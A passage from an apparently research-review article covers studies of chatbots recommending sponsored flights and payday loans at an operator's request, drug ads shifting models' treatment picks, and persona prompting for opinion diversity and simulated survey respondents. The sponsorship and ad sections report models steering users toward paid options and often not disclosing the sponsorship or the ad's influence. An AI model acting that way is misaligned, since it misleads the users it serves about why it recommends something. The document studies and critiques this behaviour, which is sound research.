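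The figures for undisclosed sponsorship are therefore much less reliable than those for how often models mentioned the sponsored flight, on which the judges largely agreed. Wu and colleagues used only one judge, GPT-4o, to detect disclosure. Using another judge might change both Claude's 98% and the gap between Claude and Grok.

The replication also matches the original less closely than Maier and colleagues suggest. They fitted a similar formula to GPT-3.5 and compared their baseline *α* of 0.81 with the original 0.86, but the two numbers seem to be on different scales. The 0.81 is the value before *σ* converts it to a probability, which would be 69%. The original figures appear to be probabilities already, because the entry for Claude, which never chose the sponsored flight in that test, is 0. On the unconverted scale, 0 would mean that Claude chose it half the time. The proper comparison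 is probably 69% with 86%.

For payday loans, the replication found promotion in 95.8% of the open models' answers and in all 200 answers from the two OpenAI models. The researchers detected promotion by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so an answer warning against payday loans would also count. They checked 30 answers by hand and put the error below 2%, but that sample is too small to establish this, since the true error could be nearly 10% even if all 30 were classified correctly. Correcting for an error of that size would still leave a very high rate.

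### What a user can add to the question

Maier and colleagues then tested whether users could protect themselves, which the original study had not done. They added one of four short instructions to the traveller's message and left the system prompt unchanged.

| Added to the user's message | Sponsored picks, ten open models | Sponsored picks, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
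| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last instruction nearly eliminated sponsored picks whichever of the three judges was used, with rates across the open models between 1.0% and 1.9%. It worked least well on IBM's granite-4.0-micro, which still picked the sponsored flight 8% of the time.

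The effect of a persona prompt asking for an independent adviser varied widely between models. It cut Qwen3.5-9B's rate from 81% to 4% and GPT-4o's from 45% to 6%, but granite's fell only from 48% to 41% and gemma-4-E4B's rose from 45% to 46%. Maier and colleagues suggest that some models treat the new role as play-acting and keep following the system prompt.

A criterion probably works better because it leaves less for the model to decide. The model can find the cheaper of two flights by comparing their prices. But an independent adviser could weigh price, comfort and reliability in many ways, and the model has to work out which way to use. The adviser role also leaves the request to favour sponsors in place, while the other three instructions either cancel that request or supply a rule that conflicts with it.

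Wu and colleagues found a similar weakness in system prompts. When they told models to act only in the customer's best interests, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but many still sometimes recommended it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often than before, frequently in over 90% of trials. The phrase "the customer's best interests", like "independent adviser", leaves the model to decide what the customer needs.

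The comparison is not entirely fair to the role, because the sponsored flight always cost more, so an instruction to pick the cheapest flight gave the model the answer the researchers were looking for. The paper's title credits the table, but the same rule without the table had already cut the open models' rate to 2.4%. Nobody tested a table without the rule, so the experiment doesn't show that formatting an answer as a table makes it neutral. It does show that models will usually follow a clear instruction from the user even when the operator prefers sponsors.

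Maier and colleagues also conclude that users can do more than the website's operator. In their test, a system prompt telling GPT-4o to act only for the customer reduced its sponsored rate from 45% to 26%, whereas the user's table instruction reduced it to zero. But that system prompt still included an instruction to favour sponsors and did not mention price. An operator who wanted unbiased recommendations could delete the line about sponsors.

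A criterion is also harder to state for most purchases. Someone looking for a moisturiser or a divorce lawyer may be asking because they don't know what to compare. Even a neutral table can contain only the options the model has. If a booking site passed only sponsored flights to its assistant, the assistant would correctly pick the cheapest of those, and the traveller would never learn about the $600 flight.

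These instructions don't help users who suspect nothing, since such users have no reason to add them. They send the ordinary request, which produced sponsored picks in nearly half the trials, and an answer that doesn't disclose the sponsorship won't make them suspicious. Someone who always states a budget and asks for the cheapest suitable option would be protected without suspecting anything, and Maier and colleagues recommend teaching this sort of habit in schools. They also expect price-comparison services to limit how much a sponsor can overcharge.

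They doubt that either remedy would help with payday loans, since a person in financial distress can't shop around. They didn't test user instructions in that experiment. Asking for the cheapest way to borrow might steer some models away from payday lenders, but the only protection supported by evidence so far is a model that leaves payday lenders out by default, as Claude 4.5 Opus did.

### An ad without an instruction

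In all these experiments, the operator asked the model to promote sponsors. An ad can also influence a model that hasn't been asked to promote anything. Mahmud Omar and colleagues, mostly at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, tested this in *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence*, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in November 2026.

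*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a study of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, using 33 patient cases written by physicians. The researchers gave each model each case either on its own or directly after a real drug ad, clearly labelled as advertising. Nothing else changed, so any difference in the answers came from the ad. In the main experiment, the model chose one of four drugs for the patient, and the ad described its product without asking the model to recommend it.

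*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026) reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. In four combinations of model and case, the share rose from 0% to 100%. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure.

The ad's effect varied widely between companies. It raised the share by more than 20 points for all three Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models. It had no clear effect on Anthropic's three most advanced models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. As with the payday lenders, a model can apparently read promotional material without following it.

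The ads did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. They mostly changed which of several medically acceptable treatments the models recommended. This limits the harm to an individual patient but makes the influence hard to notice, because a doctor who checked the answer would find nothing wrong with it. The advertised drug could still be more expensive, and a small shift repeated over many patients would earn its maker a lot of money. The researchers did not measure prescriptions, costs or patients' health.

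Only 29.9% of the models' written explanations for their choices mentioned the ad, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Jeannot adds that explanations for choosing the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's claims, while other explanations repeated 19.4%. A reader would therefore often see the advertiser's arguments without learning where they came from. Jeannot, a physician, advises colleagues to ask the model for alternatives and for its reasons for preferring one drug, and to be wary of a preference with no clinical justification. Checking the model's reasons may fail if the ad has supplied a plausible clinical one.

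The experiment differs from ChatGPT in two ways. OpenAI said when its test began that ads would not appear near health topics. It also displays ads separately from the answer, whereas the researchers put the ad in the text that the model read. If the model that writes ChatGPT's answers never receives the ads, they can't influence the answers in this way.

Promotional text can still reach a model by other routes. A chatbot that searches the web may read a manufacturer's page about its own drug, and that page may not be labelled as advertising. In Chu and Hou's skincare experiment, a made-up claim of a clinical trial was enough to make models prefer an invented brand. Keeping paid ads away from the model would not remove this influence, because a company can get it by publishing a web page.

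## How much persona detail widens the range of opinions

Telling models to act as independent advisers greatly changed the flight recommendations of some and barely affected those of others. Researchers and companies also use personas to simulate surveys and focus groups, where they want many different opinions, and some write long biographies for their personas. Recent experiments suggest that most of this detail adds little. It is less clear from them how many new opinions any persona brings out.

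### What a persona changes inside a model

A model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it updates layer by layer before picking the next word. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) examined whether a persona changes how these lists relate to one another. They gave eight open models one-sentence instructions such as "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and recorded the lists for 9,493 common words.

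To build a scale from bad to good, they took ten pairs of words with opposite meanings, subtracted the bad word's numbers from the good word's, and averaged the results. The average gives a direction, and a word's place on the scale depends on how closely its own numbers match that direction. They made 33 such scales, including liberal–conservative and soft–hard, and rebuilt them for each persona.

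In Llama 3.1 8B with no persona, a word's place on the liberal–conservative scale was unrelated to its place on the good–bad scale (a correlation of 0.02). With a liberal or conservative persona, words nearer to the persona's own side were also nearer to "good" (correlations of 0.75 for the liberal persona and 0.79 for the conservative one).

A partisan persona predictably favours its own side, but the smaller changes are more informative. The liberal persona linked "collective" with "strong" and "good", which the conservative persona barely did. Only the conservative persona linked "hard" with "good". If the instruction had pushed every word the same distance in one direction, these links between scales would have stayed the same.

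The differences between the two personas were similar in all eight models (average correlation 0.84). They also resembled the differences between two simpler word models that Kozlowski and colleagues trained on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails (0.64). So one sentence seems enough to bring out a political outlook that a model has learned from text. But podcast hosts and fundraisers are probably more partisan than most voters, so a persona could match their writing and still exaggerate what ordinary Republicans think. A persona also doesn't bring out every view, since Llama rarely denied that climate change is real even as a conservative Republican.

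### Twenty people at four levels of detail

In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested how much detail a persona needs. Seven models from different companies, including GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, answered 100 questions in March and April 2026. The questions came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and each has several reasonable answers. One is why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women.

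Yao invented 20 Americans and described each at four levels of detail. One first-level prompt reads "You are an elementary school teacher. Respond from that perspective." The second-level version begins "You are Sarah Johnson, a 34-year-old Black woman" and says that she teaches in Atlanta. The third level adds facts such as her education, income, religion and politics, and the fourth adds a life story of about 150 words. The models also answered without a persona, as "a helpful assistant".

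The personas gave their opinions in three ways. In the simplest, each persona answered the question once. In an interview, the persona answered and was then asked twice, "What else do you think about this topic?" In a group discussion, five personas spoke in turn for three rounds and could read what the others had said.

### The distance between opinions

Another model split the responses into single opinions and left out facts, practical advice and remarks such as "As a teacher, my focus is...". An embedding program then scored how similar the opinions were. Yao's main measure is the average distance between all pairs of opinions:

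*D* = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] × Σ (1 − *s*<sub>ij</sub>)

Here *n* is the number of opinions and *s*<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity between opinions *i* and *j*, so 1 − *s*<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between them. The sum covers each pair once.

Suppose a model gives three opinions about phones in schools: schools should ban them, they distract pupils, and parents need to be able to reach their children. If the first two are 0.3 apart and the third is 0.6 from both, the average distance is (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3, or 0.5.

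The average distance between statements does not rise just because a model produces more text, which is useful here because the three methods produce different numbers of answers. But it doesn't measure how many opinions the statements express. If ten statements express two opinions, five times each, and the two opinions are 0.8 apart, the average over all 45 pairs is 0.44. Ten statements that express five opinions, twice each, have the same average if the opinions are all 0.5 apart.

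### One sentence gives most of the gain

The table shows the average distance when each persona answered once.

| What the prompt described | Average of seven models | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.599 | 0.629 | 0.598 |
| An occupation | 0.659 | 0.713 | 0.666 |
| Also name, age, race, gender and location | 0.652 | 0.694 | 0.685 |
| Also education, income, religion, politics and so on | 0.655 | 0.701 | 0.676 |
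| Also a life story | 0.672 | 0.722 | 0.702 |

On average, naming an occupation gave about four-fifths of the total gain. Llama was the main exception, since further detail added about as much as the occupation had.

Adding a name, age, race, gender and location reduced the distance for Gemini, Kimi and GPT-5.4 mini, increased it for DeepSeek and Llama, and made no clear difference for Grok and Qwen. Yao suggests that an occupation has broad associations in the training text, while demographic details may push a model towards a stereotype.

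The wording of the prompts could also explain this result. In the prompts that Yao prints, only the occupation version includes the sentence "Respond from that perspective." Without it, a model may answer more as it would by default. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. It also added all the demographic details at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

Counts of opinions show a less consistent pattern than the distance between them. Models produced fewer opinions when they had a persona, and the average fell from 338 per question to 204 with the fullest descriptions. When Yao grouped similar opinions, 20 answers from personas with different occupations contained 19% more groups on average than 20 default answers. The number of groups rose for five models but fell slightly for DeepSeek and Llama, even though the average distance between their opinions had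 increased.

Yao also asked 27 people to compare pairs of answers without knowing which prompt had produced them. They chose the occupation-only answer as having the broader range of viewpoints in 38% of judgements, and the answer with demographic details in 29%. They also chose the occupation-only answer more often than the one with a life story (44% against 27%), although the life stories had scored slightly higher on distance for most models. Both differences could be due to chance, and two people who judged the same pair in the demographic comparison agreed only about half the time.

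These readers compared one answer with another. They were not asked to judge the study's main claim, that 20 personas together express a wider range of opinions than 20 default answers.

### Temperature, instructions and follow-up questions

Yao tried four simple alternatives to a persona. This table compares their average gains in distance with those from a follow-up question and an occupation. The figures cover six models, except those for temperature, which cover five.

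| Change to the default prompt | Gain in average distance |
|---|---|
| Temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.7 | 0.002 |
| A note that people vary in age, gender, race and so on | 0.002 |
| "Please consider diverse perspectives when responding" | 0.007 |
| One of five personality descriptions | 0.025 |
| "What else do you think about this topic?", asked twice | 0.053 |
| One of 20 occupations | 0.064 |

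Raising the temperature changed little beyond a few words. In one example, answers at both settings attributed men's discomfort to "a complex mix of socialization, unconscious bias, and personal insecurity". The test covered only a modest increase, but its result is consistent with what Kirsten and colleagues found.

The weak effect of asking for diverse perspectives is more surprising, because a similar request greatly widened the range of arguments in Kim and colleagues' model essays. This is probably because each model wrote those essays in a single reply, so it could avoid arguments it had already used. In Yao's test, the model wrote each answer separately from the same instruction, so it may well have considered the same few perspectives every time.

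A follow-up question keeps the model's earlier answer in context, which may be why it worked so much better than the four low-effort alternatives. Without any persona, it produced about 80% of the gain from adding an occupation. Yao recommends a one-sentence occupation as the best first step for people who build simulations. For someone who just wants to hear more views, asking "What else?" is easier and doesn't require guessing whose views are missing.

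### Do interviews and discussions reach different opinions?

Two methods could have the same average distance and still produce quite different opinions. To check for this, Yao grouped the opinions from each method and calculated what share of one method's groups had no match in the other's. If interviews produce ten groups and eight have no match in the discussions, the share is 80%.

Some groups will lack a match by chance. When Yao randomly split one model's default opinions into two halves, 29% of the groups in one half had no match in the other. Between interviews and discussions with the same five detailed personas, an average of 79% had no match. Yao subtracts the 29% from the 79%, concludes that each method misses about half of the opinions the other finds, and recommends combining methods.

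That conclusion is probably too strong, because the 29% comes from default answers, which are much more repetitive than answers from detailed personas. A fairer baseline may be the study's comparison of the five personas' single answers with their interviews. Both begin with exactly the same prompt, so a persona's first response should be much the same in each. Yet on average, 76% of the opinion groups in the personas' single answers had no match anywhere in their interviews.

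So most of the mismatch can arise from asking the same persona the same question twice. The 79% mismatch between interviews and discussions is barely higher. The three methods produced largely different opinions, but a second round of interviews might have differed from the first by nearly as much. Yao did not run that comparison for the detailed personas.

Discussions seem to make personas more alike. On the question about assertive women, the personas in a group settled on a shared account that covered childhood lessons, media portrayals and education as the remedy. In equal-sized samples, giving models the fullest personas increased the number of opinion groups by 46% in single answers but by only 15% in discussions. This gap may partly reflect the number of personas used, which was five in the discussions and 20 in the single answers.

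### More people, or different people?

Yao advises adding more personas rather than more detail about each one. Going from five personas to 20 barely changed the average distance, but the total number of opinions rose because there were four times as many answers. When Yao split the 20 personas into random groups of five, 59% to 82% of one group's opinions had no match in another's, depending on the model.

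This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it has the same weakness. For the same six models, the mismatch between five personas' single answers and interviews with those same personas was 63% to 86%. By this measure, asking different personas made no more difference than asking the same ones again.

The choice of personas may matter more than how detailed they are. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, chose sets of five from 997 written personas. One method picked the five that best represented the pool, so that as many of the other personas as possible were similar to at least one of them. Another picked the five that differed most from one another. A third had a model write new, more unusual personas and then picked the five furthest apart.

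The researchers then gave Gemma 4 31B a standard creativity test in which it had to list alternative uses for everyday objects such as a tin can. They sorted the valid answers into kinds of use and divided the number of kinds by the number of answers. They also placed the answers on a simplified map of meaning and measured their spread as the volume of the smallest shape that encloses them.

| Prompt | Kinds of use per valid answer | Spread |
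|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.29 | 1.42 |
| Five random personas | 0.33 | 1.54 |
| Five that best represent the pool | 0.34 | 1.50 |
| Five furthest apart | 0.36 | 1.96 |
| Five furthest apart, including new personas | 0.43 | 2.53 |
| A prompt designed for creativity, no persona | 0.50 | 5.15 |

The five representative personas produced less spread than the five furthest apart. Moon and colleagues conclude that the personas that best represent a population do not necessarily draw out the widest range of ideas. The difference in kinds of use between these two sets was small enough that it could be due to chance, so the new, more unusual personas support the conclusion more strongly.

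The prompt designed for creativity produced more kinds per answer than any persona set in the table, although an AI judge rated its ideas less useful (3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the task alone). Combining it with the unusual personas raised the number of kinds per answer further, to 0.58.

The ideas tested were uses for a tin can rather than political opinions, and the "population" was a collection of written descriptions. Still, a panel that is good for finding overlooked ideas can be bad for estimating what a population thinks. In a village of 95 farmers and five monks, a representative panel of five might contain no monks. A panel chosen for its differences would probably include one, who might raise an idea the farmers had overlooked, but monks would then have a fifth of the votes despite being a twentieth of the village. Neither panel is much use for understanding monks if the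 model's monk does not think like real ones.

### More distance without a new view

The studies of opinions rely heavily on the distance between sentences, which can rise even when no new opinion has been expressed. One default opinion in Yao's study was that people often mistake assertiveness for aggression. The teacher persona observed that girls who speak up in class get called "bossy" while boys get called "leaders". The teacher's version is more vivid and makes the comparison with boys explicit, but the complaint is much the same. A nurse persona could set the same complaint in a hospital, and a chef persona could set it in a kitchen. Each change of setting would add distance, especially because the model that extracted the opinions had instructions to keep the original wording.

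Disagreement can add very little distance because similarity scores often fail to account for the word "not", as Wright and colleagues' example about Claude Shannon showed. An opinion and its exact opposite may therefore count as nearly identical. This may help explain why the average distance fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.716, when Yao told the personas in the group discussions to bring out their disagreements, even though they produced 120 opinions per question instead of 72. Yao's own explanation is that a rebuttal stays on the subject of the point it rebuts.

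Moon and colleagues tested this more directly by including gibberish of the same length as a persona. The gibberish raised the average distance between valid uses from 0.188 to 0.233, more than any of their persona sets did with the same task prompt, but it also made 31% of the answers invalid. A set of prompts can therefore score well on distance just by confusing the model.

Human answers showed the opposite pattern. When people gave uses for a book, a fork and a tin can, the average distance between their answers was smaller than between the model's default answers (0.149 against 0.195), which made the model look more varied. But people gave 0.74 kinds of use per valid answer, compared with the model's 0.28.

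Other researchers have had similar trouble. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) tried a measure of this type on opinions from different roles and dropped it because it was too sensitive to wording. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) compared 21 measures and advises "Do not use Mean Pairwise Distance", which is Yao's main measure. *emb-diversity* (2026), which describes a software tool for such measurements, reports that it is still widely used.

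Yao checked the results with two other embedding programs, which ranked the prompts in a similar order, so the results are unlikely to depend on a quirk of one program. But all three could score a change of setting as a change of opinion. Yao acknowledges that the measures could give high scores to irrelevant or implausible opinions.

The study also collected no human answers to its 100 questions, so it can't show that the personas recovered views that people hold but the default answers lacked. Kim and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing a model's output with human essays. They found that including a description of the writer did little to make the model's reasons more like people's.

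## Whether a persona speaks for the group it names

To find out whether a persona represents the people it describes, researchers have to ask the model and those people the same questions. Many have now done so, partly because simulated respondents would cost far less than real ones.

### Simulated voters

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, made the best-known early case for simulated respondents. They turned each participant's answers to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, into a short first-person description that included race, gender, age, ideology, party and churchgoing. GPT-3 then completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers compared its choice with the participant's reported vote. They call a set of these simulated respondents a silicon sample.

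The simulated votes correlated with the real ones at 0.90 for the 2012 election, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020, even though GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. The totals were a little less accurate. In 2020, simulated support for Donald Trump was 47.2%, compared with 41.2% in the survey.

Silicon sampling corrects for the fact that some groups write far more of the training text than others. A model's estimate of a candidate's support is

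*P*(*v*) = Σ *P*(*v* | *b*) × *P*(*b*)

where *v* is a vote for the candidate, *b* is a type of background, and the sum covers every type. Training text may contain the wrong mix of backgrounds, *P*(*b*), so Argyle and colleagues took the mix from a representative survey. The model still has to supply *P*(*v* | *b*), which is how people of each background vote.

Suppose half of all voters are rural and half urban, and a candidate is supported by 60% of rural voters and 40% of urban voters, or 50% overall. A model that reproduced both figures accurately but weighted them by its training text, 90% of which came from urban voters, would estimate support at 42%. Drawing half the personas from each group would restore the correct 50%. But a correct total is weak evidence that the personas represent their groups, since errors about different groups can cancel out.

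The descriptions also helped GPT-3 a great deal, because party and ideology nearly determine how most Americans vote. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans in all three elections. Among independents who leaned towards neither party, it matched 53% in 2020, barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict.

Such results may depend less on *P*(*v* | *b*) than the method implies. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compared many ways of setting up a silicon sample by how well each reproduced the correlations in human survey data. Most of the set-ups that most often did better than a second sample of people used little or no demographic information.

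### A few facts or a two-hour interview

Argyle and colleagues did not expect to reproduce individual people's answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to do so with 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, on subjects from childhood to experiences of arrest, and then completed surveys and experiments. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, to imitate each person from different kinds of information.

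The table shows how often the simulated answer matched the person's own on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. The model was never given the person's answer to the question it had to predict.

| Source of the predicted answer | Matches |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample, every time | 59.3% |
| Model with a paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
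| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model with the person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, asked again two weeks later | 79.5% |

When the model simulated a person from demographic facts, it predicted their answers only about one percentage point better than guessing the most common answer would. The model mostly gave its default answer whatever the facts were. Its answers matched those of a simulation with no information about the person 75% of the time, and matched the person's own answers 61% of the time.

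Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* gives a more impressive figure from an earlier version of the study, in which simulations built from interviews matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again. This way of scoring makes every method look better than it is. In the current version, simulations built from interviews would score 87% (69.4/79.5), but giving everyone the most common answer would still score 75%. A better scale sets 0% at the accuracy of giving everyone the most common answer and 100% at people's own consistency. On that scale, simulations built from demographic facts score 5%, those built from interviews score 50%, and those built from both interviews and survey answers score 67%.

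The interviews seem to have worked because of what people said rather than how they said it. Bullet-point summaries did nearly as well as full transcripts (68.7%), and a random fifth of each transcript still gave 67.1%. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained direct answers to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring answers to about four in ten more. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

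More information did not improve every prediction. In five games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, no simulation predicted people's choices better than guessing the average choice would have. People's accounts of themselves may be a poor guide to what they do with money.

### An outsider's idea of the group

A persona can also misrepresent a group in a way that multiple-choice answers don't reveal. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue that a model told to speak as a member of a group will often sound like an outsider imagining that group. Writers seldom state their own race, age or disability, so text that mentions an identity is often about the group rather than by its members.

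The researchers tested this with 3,200 people and 16 identities, covering race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same questions after being told to "Speak from the perspective of" a person with a given identity living in America. The researchers then took 100 answers from each source and used six measures to test whether the models' answers were closer to those of group members or to the outsiders' imitations.

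The table covers the three identities with the clearest results on the question of what it is like to have that identity in America. It gives the number of comparisons, across all models and measures, in which the model was significantly closer to the outsiders.

| Identity | "What is it like to be...?" (of 24) | Two political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
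| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, models also sounded more like outsiders when imitating women (26 of 48) and Generation Z (27). GPT-4's answer about immigration as a person with impaired vision mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Blind people have opinions about immigration unrelated to their eyesight, but a sighted person imagining blindness might well start with what they couldn't see. Models did not show this effect when judging whether a message was offensive or rephrasing a sentence more positively.

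The models' answers were also less varied than those of real members of the groups on every question and almost every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of five possible positions. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, models often described people ignoring their pronouns, as though every non-binary person used "they", although one participant used both "he" and "they".

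Wang and colleagues blame flattening on text prediction, which they say rewards a model for the most likely output, and they expect newer models to have the same problem. The explanation is doubtful, because a model that predicts text perfectly would produce each view as often as it appears in the text, and much of the narrowing happens in later training. Their expectation about newer models has held up better. In Park and colleagues' test of Claude Opus 5.5, simulations of people based on demographic facts varied only 70% as much as real people. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.57 in the simulations and 0.26 in real people, so simulated liberals and conservatives were much more predictable than real ones. Using interviews and survey answers raised the variation to 87% and lowered the correlation to 0.38. The older GPT-4o lost little variation when it simulated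 people from demographic facts, so the problem depends on the model and doesn't steadily shrink with newer releases.

Wang and colleagues found that replacing "Black man" with a name common among Black men, such as Darnell Pierre, usually brought the answers closer to those of real members of the group, probably because text often comes with its author's name. Using names worked for Black men and women on most models but less well for White people, and few names would show that a person is blind. They also raised GPT-4's temperature, but this did not solve the flattening. At 1.4 the model wrote nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of four measures.

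The third alternative, for researchers who only want more varied answers, was to use personas with no sensitive identity, such as a personality type, a star sign or a few random facts about a person's pets and favourite meals. These produced at least as much variety as race, gender or age did, and they avoid the caricature that sensitive identities can bring out. For example, GPT-4 opened some replies with "Hey girl!" when playing a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when playing a White man.

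### Why demographics predict so little

Demographic facts are weak predictors of what a person thinks. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hu and Collier (2024) found that facts about annotators usually explained less than 10% of the variation in how they labelled texts, for example as offensive. Even at 10%, the best linear prediction from those facts would correlate with people's answers at only 0.32 (√0.10), and its typical error would be only 5% smaller than that of a prediction made without them (1 − √0.90).

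Fröhling and colleagues also cite Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), who compared the opinions of people with the same demographics. Agreement between them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was around 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question with equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two such people disagree a quarter of the time. Some of their agreement probably has nothing to do with demographics, since many questions have an answer that most people favour.

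Better training didn't make up for the information that demographic facts leave out. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions it would be tested on. With demographic facts alone, it matched 62.2% of people's answers, less than two points above Claude's score without such training. With interviews and survey answers, it matched 75.2%.

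A model given only demographics therefore cannot both predict individuals as accurately as possible and represent the range of opinion in their group. Suppose 60% of female teachers in their thirties favour a policy, and the model's estimate of that share is correct. Answering "in favour" for every such teacher gives the most accurate individual predictions, at 60%, but a hundred personas would then report unanimous support. If the model instead answered "in favour" at random 60% of the time, its answers would reproduce the group's split but match individual teachers only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A prompt that asks for the most likely answer can therefore hide disagreement within a group even when the model's estimate of the split is exact.

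### Newer tests against real groups

Personas can flatten the differences between groups as well as those within them. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave six models the profiles of 978 respondents to a national survey and compared the models' answers to 20 questions with the respondents' own. The models overstated concern about climate change in the less concerned groups and understated it in the more concerned groups. Country prompts produced the opposite error for Russia, exaggeration, so a researcher can't correct a persona's errors by assuming they always go in one direction.

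The models also seemed to apply the same differences between men and women to every racial group. This pattern fitted White and Hispanic Americans but not Black Americans. An audit that checked gender and race separately could miss this error.

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, tested whether models could estimate how different age groups rate online comments for offensiveness. They prompted GPT-5.2 with a persona, with a few rated examples, or with neither. On average, the estimates were off by more than 19 percentage points with the persona or with neither, and by 14 with the examples. For people aged 50 and over, the estimates were off by 28.4 points with the persona and by more than 24 with each of the other two prompts.

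Persona prompts did not always do worst. On a similar task about politeness, the examples did worst for the over-50s. On offensiveness, the persona prompt had the smallest average error on individual ratings. Its group averages can still be poor if those small errors mostly go in the same direction, because they then do not cancel out.

A few human ratings helped far more than any of the prompts. In its simplest form, the correction that Mehrotra and colleagues build on is

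corrected average = model's average on all texts + average of (human − model) on the texts people rated

If the model's average rating is 2.4, but its ratings are 0.7 higher than people's on the 25 comments that people have also rated, the corrected average is 1.7. With about 22 to 26 human ratings from the over-50s, two versions of this method reduced the error for that group to 5.6 and 5.2 points. The version with the lower error collects more ratings from groups that the model predicts badly.

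A persona can also improve a model's answers without representing anyone. In Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues' *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), three models classified social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Eleven of 21 personas significantly improved Mistral-Medium's classifications, and "atheist" and "not lonely" were among the best. There is no obvious reason why people who aren't lonely would be better at recognising hate speech. All the models tended to label harmless posts offensive, but they did so less often with the most successful personas.

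Yang and colleagues also compared personas with six real groups, defined by age and ethnicity, on commonsense questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Naming a group in the prompt did not significantly improve the match with that group's answers. Labels were nearly the same across personas, with agreement of 0.84 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Some of that agreement is reasonable, because these tasks leave less room for opinion than labelling hate speech does.

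### Training on a group's own writing

An alternative to prompting is to fine-tune a model on text written by members of a group. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* with OpinionGPT, a set of small models trained on Reddit forums where members of a group answer questions, such as r/AskAGerman. They compared it with persona prompts for the same base model, Phi-3, using ten groups and 193 questions from the World Values Survey.

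Fine-tuning brought the answers closer to the real ones for all ten groups, and closer than persona prompts did for eight of them. Persona prompts understated the disagreement within groups, often giving a single stereotyped answer, while the fine-tuned models often overstated it.

Williams and colleagues then checked whether the models' answers reflected which opinions the same people tend to hold. Suppose half a population supports a new motorway, half supports a new railway, and nobody supports both. A model that got both totals right but treated the two opinions as unrelated would predict that a quarter of people support both, which would mislead a politician looking for a compromise.

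For each pair of questions, the researchers measured whether groups that scored higher on one also scored higher on the other. They then correlated the models' pattern with the pattern in the human data. Two random halves of the human data correlated at 0.999. Both methods did very poorly, with persona prompts at 0.158 and fine-tuning, which had been better on single questions, at 0.090. The test compared only ten group averages and used one small model, so larger models may do better. In Park and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on interviews and survey answers reduced but did not remove the distortions in how attitudes go together.

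### When a persona helps, and what to put in it

Fröhling and colleagues investigated why some studies find that personas help and others find that they don't. They used the general social surveys of the United States and Germany and both countries' parts of the World Values Survey, with 12,679 participants across the four surveys. Six open models from the Llama and Qwen families answered once for each participant, with and without a persona built from five of that person's other answers.

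From each survey, the researchers chose the ten questions on which people disagreed least and the ten on which they disagreed most. Where the options had no order, they measured disagreement by normalised entropy, as Hu and colleagues did in SimBench. For ordered scales they used a measure called dissention:

*D* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(1 − |*x*<sub>i</sub> − *μ*|/*d*)

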